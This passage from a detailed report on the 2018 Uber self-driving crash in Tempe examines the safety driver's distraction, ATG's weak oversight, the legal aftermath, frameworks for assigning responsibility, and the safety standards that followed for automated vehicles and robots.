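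This research only partly explains Vasquez's conduct. In the 1993 study, people neglected the gauges because the researchers had given them other things to do. ATG gave Vasquez little else to do for most of the trip, so if she was watching television, she had chosen the competing task herself.

### What ATG did about the risk

ATG's operating rules required drivers to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. ATG told the NTSB that the hovering posture was meant to keep drivers vigilant as well as ready. The company allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half continuous hours, though it recommended one every two and a half. Fatigue did not contribute to this crash, since Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes and had had time for a normal night's sleep.

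Until autumn 2017, a second employee, called an "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, ATG gave both jobs to the driver, after replacing the laptop with a tablet on which the driver could log an event with one or two touches. ATG described the change as an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez had started her training as a tagger and switched to training as a sole driver on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

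The NTSB found two problems with the change from two operators to one. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and ATG had lost a second person watching the road. The board also said the second person had helped remind the driver what the job was. That may be the most important point for this crash, because it is hard to imagine Vasquez looking into the console for 26 seconds, with a television programme playing, while a colleague sat beside her and said nothing.

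With one person in each car, the driver-facing camera was ATG's only way of knowing what that person was doing. Managers told investigators that they spot-checked the videos at random, but ATG could not document how often. It also said that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG found 18 drivers through such checks who had broken the ban on using phones. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary scheme listed phone use at the wheel among the offences that led to dismissal.

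Because ATG mostly looked at video after a complaint, 18 is a minimum, and ATG could not have known the full number. Nobody had complained about Vasquez, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed her videos. She had no disciplinary record, and ATG had given her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. A manager who had watched video of even one trip like that of 18 March could have seen the problem in a few minutes.

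ATG also had no one whose full-time job was to notice such gaps. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also the safety manager. The ban on phones was part of a larger booklet, and drivers did not sign it separately. ATG had a drug-testing policy modelled on federal rules but applied it sporadically, and Vasquez never took a drug test before or during her employment. Her supervisor reached the scene immediately after the crash but did not ask for one, although the policy required it. A police specialist who examined her that night saw no grounds for testing, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, but the missed tests show that ATG did not consistently follow its own rules.

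### Robbie Miller's warning

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the test cars, emailed Uber executives and lawyers to warn them about accidents involving the cars. The news site The Information published the email that December. Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He said the accidents usually resulted from poor behaviour by the operator or the technology, The Drive reported in *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash*. According to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, the recipients included the head of the division, and The Information checked Miller's claims with current and former employees.

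Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with ATG's official record, which lists 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, or about two a month. Damage nearly every other day would mean a dozen or more incidents in February alone. Miller may have counted minor scrapes, or damage that happened while a person was driving, which the official record leaves out. Either way, the email is better evidence that managers knew about drivers' poor conduct than of how often the software failed.

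*Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018) reports that Miller also complained that some drivers seemed not to have been properly trained or vetted, and proposed putting a co-driver back in each car. The complaint about training does not fit Vasquez very well, because she had completed a three-week course with practice on a closed track, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a cause. The co-driver proposal does apply to her, since she was alone in the car, and ATG adopted it after Herzberg's death. ATG had only five days before the crash to change the staffing of the whole fleet, but it could have grounded the fleet in an afternoon, as it did on 19 March.

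### Wilful distraction or a badly designed job

Two facts support the view that Vasquez was simply careless. She put the phone in the console before she left the garage, so she had not drifted into distraction during the trip. She also knew the rule against phones, which ATG taught in the first week of training. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

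A page later, the same report calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also finds that ATG's inadequate safety culture created conditions that contributed to the distraction. In his added statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the safety driver knew the rule, asked why anyone would break it, and answered that she had made the same trip 73 times without trouble. He also accused ATG of complacency for deciding that it could do without the second person because everything was going so well.

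The two descriptions can both be true, because a deliberate act can also be predictable. A company that employs hundreds of people to sit alone in cars that almost always drive themselves, and rarely checks what they do, can expect some of them to use their phones, even though it cannot predict which ones. ATG did not need the research to know this, because it had already caught 18 of them doing so.

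Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, push the case against the company further than the NTSB did. They note that the crash at first looks like a case of "absent supervision", in which designers fail to plan for a supervisor who is not paying attention, but argue that ATG had a means of oversight, the cameras, and neglected it. Their account of the cameras is good, but they wrongly report that the NTSB declared the company's inadequate safety culture the official cause. The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and blamed the safety culture for ATG's contributing failures.

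A separate question is whether a badly designed job excuses the person who does it. Devitt (2022), who studies responsibility in military teams that work with AI, distinguishes "bad apples", who choose to do wrong, from "cooked apples", good people whose organisation puts them in an untenable position. On Devitt's account, people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Someone who lacked the relevant information is not to blame unless their own actions kept them from having it.

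Vasquez falls under that exception. She was unaware that Herzberg was in the road only because she was not looking, and nobody had forced her to look away. She was also physically able to brake. But ATG was responsible for setting up the job so that an ordinary lapse would be caught before it killed someone, and it had not done so. Devitt's conditions therefore give her some of the blame without reducing the company's. Her guilty plea in 2023 settled her criminal responsibility but did not establish what would have prevented the crash.

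The evidence favours changing the safety driver's job. ATG could not have relied on finding 254 people in Tempe who would never look at a phone, but it could have put a second person in each car, as it had until the previous autumn, or had someone watch the videos from the cameras it already owned.

### What ATG changed before it resumed testing

When ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed most of the arrangements described above.

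| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two, whom ATG called "mission specialists" |
| Logging events | The driver, on the tablet | The passenger, who also watches the road |
| Checks on attention | Infrequent reviews of recorded video | A camera that detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor |
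| Time in the driving seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break required after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break required after 2 |
| Ban on phones | Part of a larger booklet | A separate policy that each person signs |
| Drug tests | Sporadic | Regular, before hiring and at random |
| Responsibility for safety | The head of operations, as an extra duty | A separate department under an experienced safety manager, independent of the developers |

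Existing drivers also had to take at least 30 more hours of training, and ATG introduced yearly recertification. Any employee could now report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop, which gave people in Miller's position a formal way to do so.

The gaze data allow a rough estimate of how the new camera would have performed. If "several seconds" meant three, the camera would have chimed seven times in the three minutes before the crash. It would have chimed during the final glance about three seconds before impact, leaving Vasquez just under two seconds to look up, understand what she saw and brake hard enough to stop. If the threshold was five seconds, the last chime would have come as she was already looking up. The camera would probably have helped more much earlier. The 26.5-second glance on the first lap would have triggered a report to her supervisor more than 20 minutes before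 the crash. Someone who acted on it promptly could have ended the trip.

The Volvo experiment suggests that a chime keeps a driver's eyes on the road but cannot make the driver ready to act. Drivers in the insurers' study also learned to work around their reminders. ATG's arrangement was stricter than Tesla's because a supervisor saw the reports and a colleague sat in the car.

In flight-simulator research published in 2001, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-pilot crews missed automation failures about as often as pilots flying alone. Both members of a crew can come to trust the same machine, so adding a second person does not necessarily make the crew more watchful. The second person in ATG's cars probably did more to prevent open rule-breaking than to catch the software's mistakes.

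The NTSB was guarded about these changes. It said that adding the second person and live monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight, and thought the organisational changes might bring the most benefit in the long run. Its one recommendation to ATG was to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Airlines have long used such systems, and ATG had hired an aviation specialist to lead the work. In May 2019 the company told investigators that the work would take four to five years. Uber agreed to sell ATG in December 2020, less than two years into the plan.

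## Who was blamed and who paid after the crash

Arizona prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with a crime over Elaine Herzberg's death. Uber was never charged, and it settled privately with two of Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash. No court ruled on whether the company had been negligent or its software defective, so courts assigned blame for far fewer causes than the NTSB identified.

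### Why Uber never faced a charge

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have decided whom to charge, since Tempe is in that county. But the office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). To avoid a conflict of interest, it passed the case to the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, who agreed to review it only to decide whether to file charges.

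In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) told her Maricopa counterpart that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She wrote that Maricopa therefore no longer had a conflict of interest, and returned the case for it to consider other charges. She also thought that the crash video probably misrepresented what had happened, and advised the police to have an expert work out what a person in the driving seat would or should have seen, and when. The lighting study that the police obtained that year largely answered that question, and its findings were unfavourable to Vasquez.

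Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on the company's safety management. Her decision allowed the Maricopa office, which had ties to Uber, to prosecute the company's employee. But that office could hardly have reopened the question of Uber's guilt without reviving the conflict of interest that had made it give up the case.

### What it would have taken to convict the company

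Arizona's criminal code (section 13-305) gives prosecutors two main ways to convict a company of a serious offence. They can show that the company failed to carry out a specific legal duty, or that its directors, or a manager senior enough to shape policy, committed the offence on its behalf, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A felony by an ordinary employee is usually not enough, so Vasquez's conduct alone would not have made Uber criminally liable.

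Arizona companies have been convicted of negligent homicide. In 2010 a state appeals court upheld such a conviction against a utility, Far West Water & Sewer, after a worker died in a sewage tank. The company had also broken a workplace safety rule, which gave the jury a written standard to judge it by.

Prosecutors would have struggled to find a similar rule that Uber had broken. Arizona's transport department had advertised that testing needed "no special permits or licensing", so the company had no safety plan to file and no permit conditions to break. Prosecutors would have had to build the case on the conduct of senior managers and, for negligent homicide, prove beyond reasonable doubt that a manager's criminal negligence had caused Herzberg's death.

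Prosecutors had some evidence of the risk. By February 2018 ATG had caught 18 drivers using phones, yet it still sent drivers out alone, and Robbie Miller had emailed executives a warning five days before the crash. Causation would have been harder to prove, because Uber's lawyers could have told the jury that the driver was streaming television against a rule she had been taught. The jury could still have found that ATG should have foreseen this, but the jurors would all have had to agree. Polk could reasonably have expected to lose such a case, but "no basis" is a stronger claim. She did not explain it, so nobody outside her office can tell whether she found no offence or only a weak case.

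### The prosecution of Vasquez

A grand jury indicted Vasquez on 27 August 2020. The charge became public on 15 September, when she pleaded not guilty and the court released her until a trial set for February 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2020). The trial was postponed repeatedly. Vasquez first spoke to a journalist about the crash for a Wired feature published in March 2022, when the trial was still pending, according to Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame*.

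A grand jury decides whether there is "probable cause" to put someone on trial, normally after hearing only the prosecution's evidence. The NTSB uses the same phrase in an unrelated sense. In 2021 Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, filed *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, which asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury.

The best argument from Vasquez's lawyers concerned the standard of care. Negligent homicide depends on how far a person fell short of what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. The lawyers wrote that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car, when the right comparison was with someone else whose job was to monitor an automated one. The difference matters because research on automation complacency suggests that people in that job often stop watching.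 Comparing her with other monitors would not necessarily have cleared her, since the legal standard is what a reasonable monitor would do, not what the average one does. A reasonable monitor might well lose focus now and then, but would probably not look down for a third of the drive, as Vasquez did.

Kratter and Morrison also listed what the grand jury had not heard:

- ATG had not designed its software to expect jaywalkers.
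- ATG had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and according to the lawyers Vasquez did not know this.
- ATG had recently removed the second person from the car.
- An Uber whistleblower had warned a detective that the company would not be forthcoming.

They also accused the police of letting Uber steer the investigation. Uber's staff had come to the scene that night, and the police depended on them to explain technology that only Uber understood. This was a weakness because Uber stood to gain if the police blamed the driver. However, NTSB investigators found that ATG's data on the car's movements matched the records in Volvo's own modules.

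Vasquez's lawyers overstated their case in places. They wrote that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns" because it came ninth and tenth in the board's numbered findings. But those findings follow the order of the report's analysis, not their importance, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The lawyers also wrote that she had driven the loop 73 times without meeting a jaywalker, which is hard to reconcile with her telling investigators that she routinely met jaywalkers in the test cars.

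A judge denied the motion. In June 2022 the lawyers wrote to the Maricopa County attorney, Rachel Mitchell, whose office had just announced that it was firing a prosecutor for, among other things, misleading grand juries in unrelated cases. They said the same kind of failure had tainted Vasquez's case. The office replied that the court had already settled the matter, ABC15 reported.

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said of the decision to put her in the car alone, "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation,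 according to Newsday (2023).

Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more serious state of mind than the criminal negligence in the original charge. But endangerment did not require prosecutors to prove that she caused a death, the issue on which ATG's failures would have helped her most.

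### Uber's settlement and the claim against Tempe

The family's lawyer announced at the end of March 2018 that Uber had resolved the matter with Herzberg's husband and daughter. Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018) gave no terms, and Uber declined to comment. Reuters called it a settlement, but the lawyer's statement said "resolved", a word Phoenix New Times quoted in its headline, *Uber 'Resolves' Matter With Family of Arizona Woman Killed by Self-Driving Car*.

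Kratter and Morrison think Uber settled quickly to avoid discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over its documents. That is plausible, as Miller had sent his email only two weeks before the settlement. But Uber also had a simpler reason to settle, because in American law an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. The family could have won by showing that Vasquez had been careless on shift, without proving anything about the software, and Uber's own camera had recorded her looking down. Blaming her would not have protected Uber from this claim, though it might have helped the company's reputation.

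Herzberg's own conduct would probably not have defeated the claim either, because Arizona reduces a victim's damages in proportion to their share of the fault but does not usually bar recovery.

The same two relatives also filed a claim for $5 million each against the city of Tempe in autumn 2018. They argued that the city had created a danger by laying a brick path across a median where people were not supposed to cross. Arizona requires such a claim before anyone can sue a city. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Tempe had not responded by February 2019.

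The bricks looked like a footpath, but signs prohibited crossing there, and no pedestrian deaths or injuries had been recorded on that stretch in the previous ten years. The city replaced the bricks at about the time of the claim, but the relatives could not have used this to prove negligence. American courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs for that purpose, to avoid discouraging owners from fixing hazards. The same rule would have limited what a jury heard about ATG's decision to put a second person back in each car and keep Volvo's automatic braking on.

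### Why no court ruled on negligence or a defect

The settlement ended the relatives' dispute with Uber, and the guilty plea meant there was no trial, where a jury would have heard about ATG's decisions. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) calls the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions of civil liability for AI systems.

Even a lawsuit might not have settled whether the car was defective. Product liability mainly concerns companies that sell or supply products, and ATG was testing its own prototype. A court would probably have found it easier to ask whether ATG had tested the car carelessly.

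Federal law (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)) prohibits using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident. The rule keeps the board out of disputes about fault and gives companies less reason to withhold information from investigators. The family's lawyers therefore could not have presented jurors with the NTSB's finding of an "inadequate safety culture". They would have had to prove it themselves with their own experts, ATG's documents and the testimony of its employees.

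Federal regulations allow litigants to use the factual reports that NTSB investigators write before the board draws its conclusions, so a jury could have seen much of the data on the car's last seconds. The ban on using the board's own report applies only to civil suits, and Vasquez's lawyers attached the full report to their motion in the criminal case.

| Party | NTSB's finding | Legal result |
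|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: she failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her | Indicted for negligent homicide; pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years of supervised probation |
| Uber | Contributing factors: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and too little protection against automation complacency | No charge; a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter |
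| Volvo | Not among the causes | None |
| Arizona | Contributing factor: the transport department's insufficient oversight of testing | None |
| Herzberg | Contributing factor: crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired | None; no court decided her share of the fault |

The list of causes does not include Volvo, even though it had enabled ATG to build a car in which Volvo's own safety systems switched off. The suppliers quickly distanced themselves from the crash. Volvo said that it had no part in the testing, and the president of Velodyne, which made the lidar, told Bloomberg that the sensor could detect Herzberg but did not control when the car braked.

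### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, whether or not anyone intended it, and that this protects the technological system. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

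Parts of the Tempe case fit this description well. Uber designed the car to depend on Vasquez in an emergency but gave her no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The company then helped the police investigate her. Kratter and Morrison quote a press interview in which an Uber engineer accused the company of blaming Herzberg and Vasquez even though "we all knew Perception was broken", meaning the software that identified objects. Devitt, who writes about military operators, predicts that society will tend to punish the operator after an incident because it wants someone to be accountable.

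The strongest argument for holding Vasquez responsible is that, although she had no influence over the software, she could have watched the road and braked, as Uber employed her to do. She knew the company's rule against phones. Arizona law also bars people from viewing television or similar images while driving, although her lawyers argued that she was monitoring the car, not driving it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez was looking away, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447 made their mistakes while trying to make sense of confusing instruments.

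This reply shows that Vasquez was not an innocent scapegoat, but she may still have taken blame that belonged to others, because Elish's argument can also apply to an operator who did something wrong. The dates complicate that argument. Uber had settled with the relatives more than two years before the indictment, and Polk had cleared the company 17 months before it. The prosecution of Vasquez therefore did not cause either outcome, though early blame from the police may have influenced Polk.

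Uber also lost permission to test in Arizona and later gave up its self-driving business. But the courts examined only Vasquez's conduct, so hers is the only wrongdoing on the legal record. That record is misleading about the crash, even if she deserved her conviction.

### Attempts to model who was responsible

Researchers have tried to set out responsibility for the crash more formally. Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, written with Alexander Pretschner, uses a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each one that shows how the others determine it. In this model each variable is either true or false:

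- D is true if the driver tries to change the car's course.
- S is true if Uber's software tries to, and E is true if Volvo's emergency brake does.
- T is true if the course changes, so T = S ∨ E ∨ D, where ∨ means "or".
- P is true if the car hits the pedestrian, so P = ¬T, where ¬ means "not".

Uber's variable, U, controls the software (S = U). When U is true, it also disables Volvo's brake. Otherwise, the brake follows Volvo's variable, V.

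In the model, a party is a cause of the crash if changing that party's variable prevents it. When D, U and V are all false, the car hits the pedestrian. Changing either D (the driver) or U (Uber) to true prevents the crash, so both are causes. The model cannot determine which of them should be accountable.

The result depends on the design of the car. If the human has no control, then T = S ∨ E, so changing D makes no difference and Uber is the only accountable party. The paper notes that companies may prefer to keep a human in the loop because the system can then make mistakes without the manufacturer being clearly accountable. This is close to Elish's concern, though the paper reaches it through a different argument.

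Kacianka rules Volvo out because Uber always disables Volvo's brake. But the equations cannot describe the Tempe crash, where U would have to be false because Uber's software failed to act, and true because Uber had disabled the brake. Splitting U into two variables solves the problem. Let X be true if Uber disables the brake, so that E = V ∧ ¬X, where ∧ means "and", and let S vary separately. In the actual crash, D and S were false, and V and X were true. Changing D, S or X would each have prevented the collision, assuming that Volvo's brake would have worked. Changing V would not have, so Volvo is no longer a cause. Uber now has two causes and the driver one, but the count does not measure blame. A modeller could just as easily split the driver's conduct into bringing the phone and looking at it.

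Ryan and colleagues separate four kinds of responsibility: the tasks that go with a role, causing an outcome, legal liability and moral responsibility. They diagram who had which task before the crash and mark what went wrong with each, labelling "warning of collision" as "late", for example. In their summary, the safety driver, Uber, Herzberg and the regulators all helped cause the crash, but only the driver is legally liable, because of her guilty plea. They mark liability as "not tested" for each of Uber's failures, from its weak monitoring of drivers to the disabled brakes.

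They conclude that failures by others had increased the burden of risk on the safety driver. They also hold Uber morally responsible, as an institution, for its poor safety culture. They are more hesitant to hold it responsible for its inadequate risk analysis, which may not have been fully voluntary because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. They could not trace decisions to particular managers, an example of what philosophers call the problem of many hands.

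Their diagram lists no known legal duty for Uber's risk analysis or safety culture. That may be right about specific statutes, but negligence law generally requires anyone who creates a risk on a public road to take reasonable care. They also base the driver's moral accountability partly on the court case and the NTSB's report, so the diagram shows that people blamed her but cannot help decide whether that blame was excessive.

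Neither model divides responsibility into shares. An Arizona jury in a civil trial would have had to assign each party at fault a percentage.

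## How safety engineering changed, in cars and in other robots

No court ruled on how carefully Uber should have tested its car, so engineers and industry groups have largely set the expectations for later tests. Some of their advice predates the crash. For decades, engineers had designed warehouse and factory machines to stop for unidentified obstacles.

### Choosing and watching test drivers

In March 2015, SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, published J3018, its guidance on testing prototype self-driving cars. NTSB investigators noted that it covered the training and oversight of safety drivers. SAE also advised developers to start on simple routes and move to harder ones in stages. This guidance was available to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) three years before the crash, but the company was not required to follow it.

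The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme within SAE, went into more detail in November 2019, the month in which the NTSB adopted its report. AVSC (2019) recommends that companies:

- hire only people who have held a licence for three years, with no serious traffic violation in that time, and test them for drugs;
- train them in a classroom, then on a closed course where instructors create faults that the car cannot handle, and only then on public roads under supervision;
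- give them a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving;
- ban drivers from using personal phones while the car is moving;
- monitor and record drivers' attention, with instant warnings or periodic reviews of the data.

The consortium also wants recruits who expect the car to fail, because staying alert gets harder as failures become rarer.

Some of ATG's old arrangements could still have met the consortium's recommendations. A company without instant warnings only has to review its trip data "periodically", and ATG's managers could have claimed that their spot checks did this. The consortium lets each company set its own maximum working hours and offers as models the federal limits for pilots, truckers and rail workers, which range from 8 to 12 hours. ATG's ten-hour limit would have fallen within that range. The consortium recommends a second person in the car only during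 early-stage testing, although its own reasoning implies that the driver's job gets harder as the car improves.

SAE revised J3018 in December 2020, mainly to add the consortium's guidance, according to SAE's summary of the new edition. SAE also upgraded the document from an information report to a recommended practice, though it is still voluntary. Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, argued on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2024), that everyone testing automated vehicles should conform to it.

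The developer Argo AI let the certification company TÜV SÜD audit how it chose, trained and oversaw its test drivers, as AVSC announced in December 2021. But a lawsuit accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis, according to *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026).

Even good drivers need a company that notices when its precautions stop working. The NTSB urged ATG to finish its safety management system, which serves this purpose. Such a system has four parts: safety policy assigns responsibilities, risk management finds hazards and decides how to control them, safety assurance checks that the controls still work, and safety promotion covers training and communication. The NTSB treated ATG's rare reviews of its driver videos as a failure of safety assurance.

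### What a safety case must contain

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each smaller claim. It also defines where and under what conditions the main claim applies, because evidence from a quiet suburb at 25 mph does little to show that a vehicle is safe on an arterial road at 45 mph.

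On 1 April 2020, the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for such arguments. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* called it the car industry's first standard dedicated to fully autonomous vehicles. The standard is 281 pages long but contains no test that a car must pass. Koopman, who worked on it at the company Edge Case Research, told the magazine, "We're not standardizing the product."

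Under UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), developers must write a safety case that covers nearly all the material needed to judge the product. The standard includes long lists of topics to consider, but these are not meant to be complete, and design teams are expected to add hazards of their own.

The table shows part of an illustrative safety case for one hazard, a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The main claim might be that the test car does not expose such a person to unreasonable risk on mapped Tempe streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, in dry weather, by day or night. The last column compares the supporting claims with what ATG had on the night of the crash.

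| Supporting claim | Evidence that would support it | ATG in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows how often people cross this way | Counts on each route at different hours | Drivers' reports of jaywalkers and about 50,000 trips along the route, but no plan for the hazard |
| The software predicts the crossing from at least 42 metres away, the stopping distance within ATG's braking limits | Night-time track tests with dummies, some pushing bicycles | Software that expected pedestrians to cross only near crosswalks |
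| A wrong or changing label does not spoil the prediction | Replays of recorded drives with altered labels | Software that discarded past positions whenever the label changed |
| If the prediction fails, a separate system brakes | Track tests with the main software's braking commands blocked | Volvo's emergency braking switched off |
| If that fails too, the safety driver brakes in time | Takeover tests and scheduled reviews of where drivers look | Cameras, infrequent reviews and 18 drivers caught using phones |

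The argument also has to show how the layers combine. Suppose the software missed one crossing in 100. In simulations of the crash, Volvo's braking system failed to avoid Herzberg in 3 of 20 versions, and Vasquez was looking away for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. If the three failures were independent, all three would occur together in about 1 in 2,000 crossings (0.01 × 0.15 × 0.34). With Volvo's system off, the other two would occur together in about 1 in 300 (0.01 × 0.34).

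The first number in that calculation is invented, and the layers probably don't fail independently. A bicycle draped with bags might confuse both the software and Volvo's system, and safety drivers look away more when the software rarely fails. A careful reviewer would therefore want evidence about the layers failing together, but nobody at ATG had the full-time job of asking for it.

A company can still write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe car. In Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that one kind of assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while a self-assessment relies on experts inside the development team to make the technical judgements. The company does not have to show the case to the public or any other outsider. An assessor's report gives the degree of conformity but not the case's contents,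 so people who share the road with the car have to trust the company and its assessor.

UL 4600 was also aimed at finished vehicles. While UL was still approving the first edition, the NTSB noted that the standard would probably not contain comprehensive guidance for testing prototypes. J3018 was closer to ATG's situation in 2018.

Safety cases for finished vehicles fill a gap left by the older car standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, an April 2026 SAE paper, argues that those standards, which cover hardware and software failures or functional deficiencies, are insufficient for highly automated vehicles. The Tempe crash shows why checking for broken parts is not enough, since ATG's system reported no failure during the trip.

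### Which documents cite the crash

The crash's clearest documented influence is on Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance for companies testing automated vehicles. Members of the state task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the circumstances of the crash, and the way ATG ran its tests, had "significantly influenced" the guidance. Hekmatnejad et al. and Bansal et al. also cite the crash as a reason for their work on perception software.

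The industry consortium's guidance on test drivers never mentions Tempe, but its acknowledgements list Uber ATG alongside Daimler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota. Its two-hour breaks, attention monitoring and two-person crews resemble the rules ATG had adopted by December 2018. ATG may well have brought those rules to the consortium, though other members could already have had similar ones. J3018 then incorporated the consortium's text, so any influence Tempe had on J3018 was indirect.

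On its page about the standard's principles, UL explains that traditional safety practices have to change to accommodate products that operate without human intervention. That reason for the standard would have existed without the crash.

### Stopping without knowing what is there

A warehouse vehicle can stop for a person without recognising one. It usually does this with a safety laser scanner, a simple kind of lidar with a rotating mirror. The scanner measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so a pulse that returns after 10 nanoseconds has hit something 1.5 metres away. Engineers define a protective field within the area it scans, and the vehicle stops if the scanner detects anything in that field, whether a person, a pallet or a dropped glove.

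Many scanners also have a larger warning field, in which the vehicle only slows down. Robot arms can use the same arrangement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, a November 2026 paper, describes arms whose speed falls linearly from normal at the edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. If those edges are at distances d₁ and d₀ from the robot, the arm moves at (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀) of its normal speed when a person is at distance d. An advantage of this simple rule is that a safety assessor can understand it.

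These scanners were developed long before the Tempe crash. According to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), the German sensor maker released an early area scanner in 1976 and its first modern safety laser scanner in 1994. Before that, automated vehicles relied on bump strips, which work only on contact, so the vehicles had to move very slowly.

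The protective field has to be longer than the vehicle's stopping distance. SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O Operating Instructions* (2022) defines the stopping distance as the total distance the vehicle travels while the scanner reacts, the controls react, and the brakes act. Engineers add supplements for errors and wear.

In this example, a warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Its scanner and controls together take 0.3 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it at 1.5 m/s². The supplements to its stopping distance are 10 centimetres for measuring error, 15 for a foot that sticks out ahead of the leg the scanner detects, and 10 for worn brakes.

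| | At 1.5 m/s | At 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting (speed × 0.3 s) | 0.45 m | 0.90 m |
| Braking distance (v²/2a) | 0.75 m | 3.00 m |
| Stopping distance | 1.20 m | 3.90 m |
| Supplements | 0.35 m | 0.35 m |
| Protective field needed | 1.55 m | 4.25 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The faster robot could use an indoor scanner such as SICK's *microScan3*, which offers protective fields of up to 9 metres. The company's outdoor model, the *outdoorScan3*, has a protective field of only 4 metres, so the manual's instructions would require the robot to slow to about 2.9 m/s.

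These engineers also have to deal with false alarms, as ATG did. Dust or welding sparks can trigger a needless stop, so by default the scanner must detect an object on two successive turns of its mirror. Engineers can raise that number, but each extra turn lengthens the reaction time, so they have to lengthen the field to match. ATG's action suppression also delayed the car's response to allow for confirmation, but it lasted a full second, in which the car covered nearly 19 metres. ATG did not allow for that distance, which would have meant starting the check at least 19 metres earlier.

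According to the manual, the calculation counts only the vehicle's speed and assumes that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still". If someone walks straight at the slower robot at 1.5 m/s, the two meet about half a second after the person enters the field, while the robot is still moving at nearly 1.2 m/s. Trained warehouse staff will usually stop or step aside, but a toddler on a pavement may not.

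### Robot safety standards in 2026

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of the standards that robot makers follow, and each covers particular machines in particular places.

| Standard | Machines | State in 2026 | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks in warehouses and factories | 2023 edition, with a revision in draft | Public zones and public roads |
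| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, such as factory arms | Revised in 2025 | Risks that come from a robot moving around |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement in the approval phase by mid-year | Industrial and medical uses |
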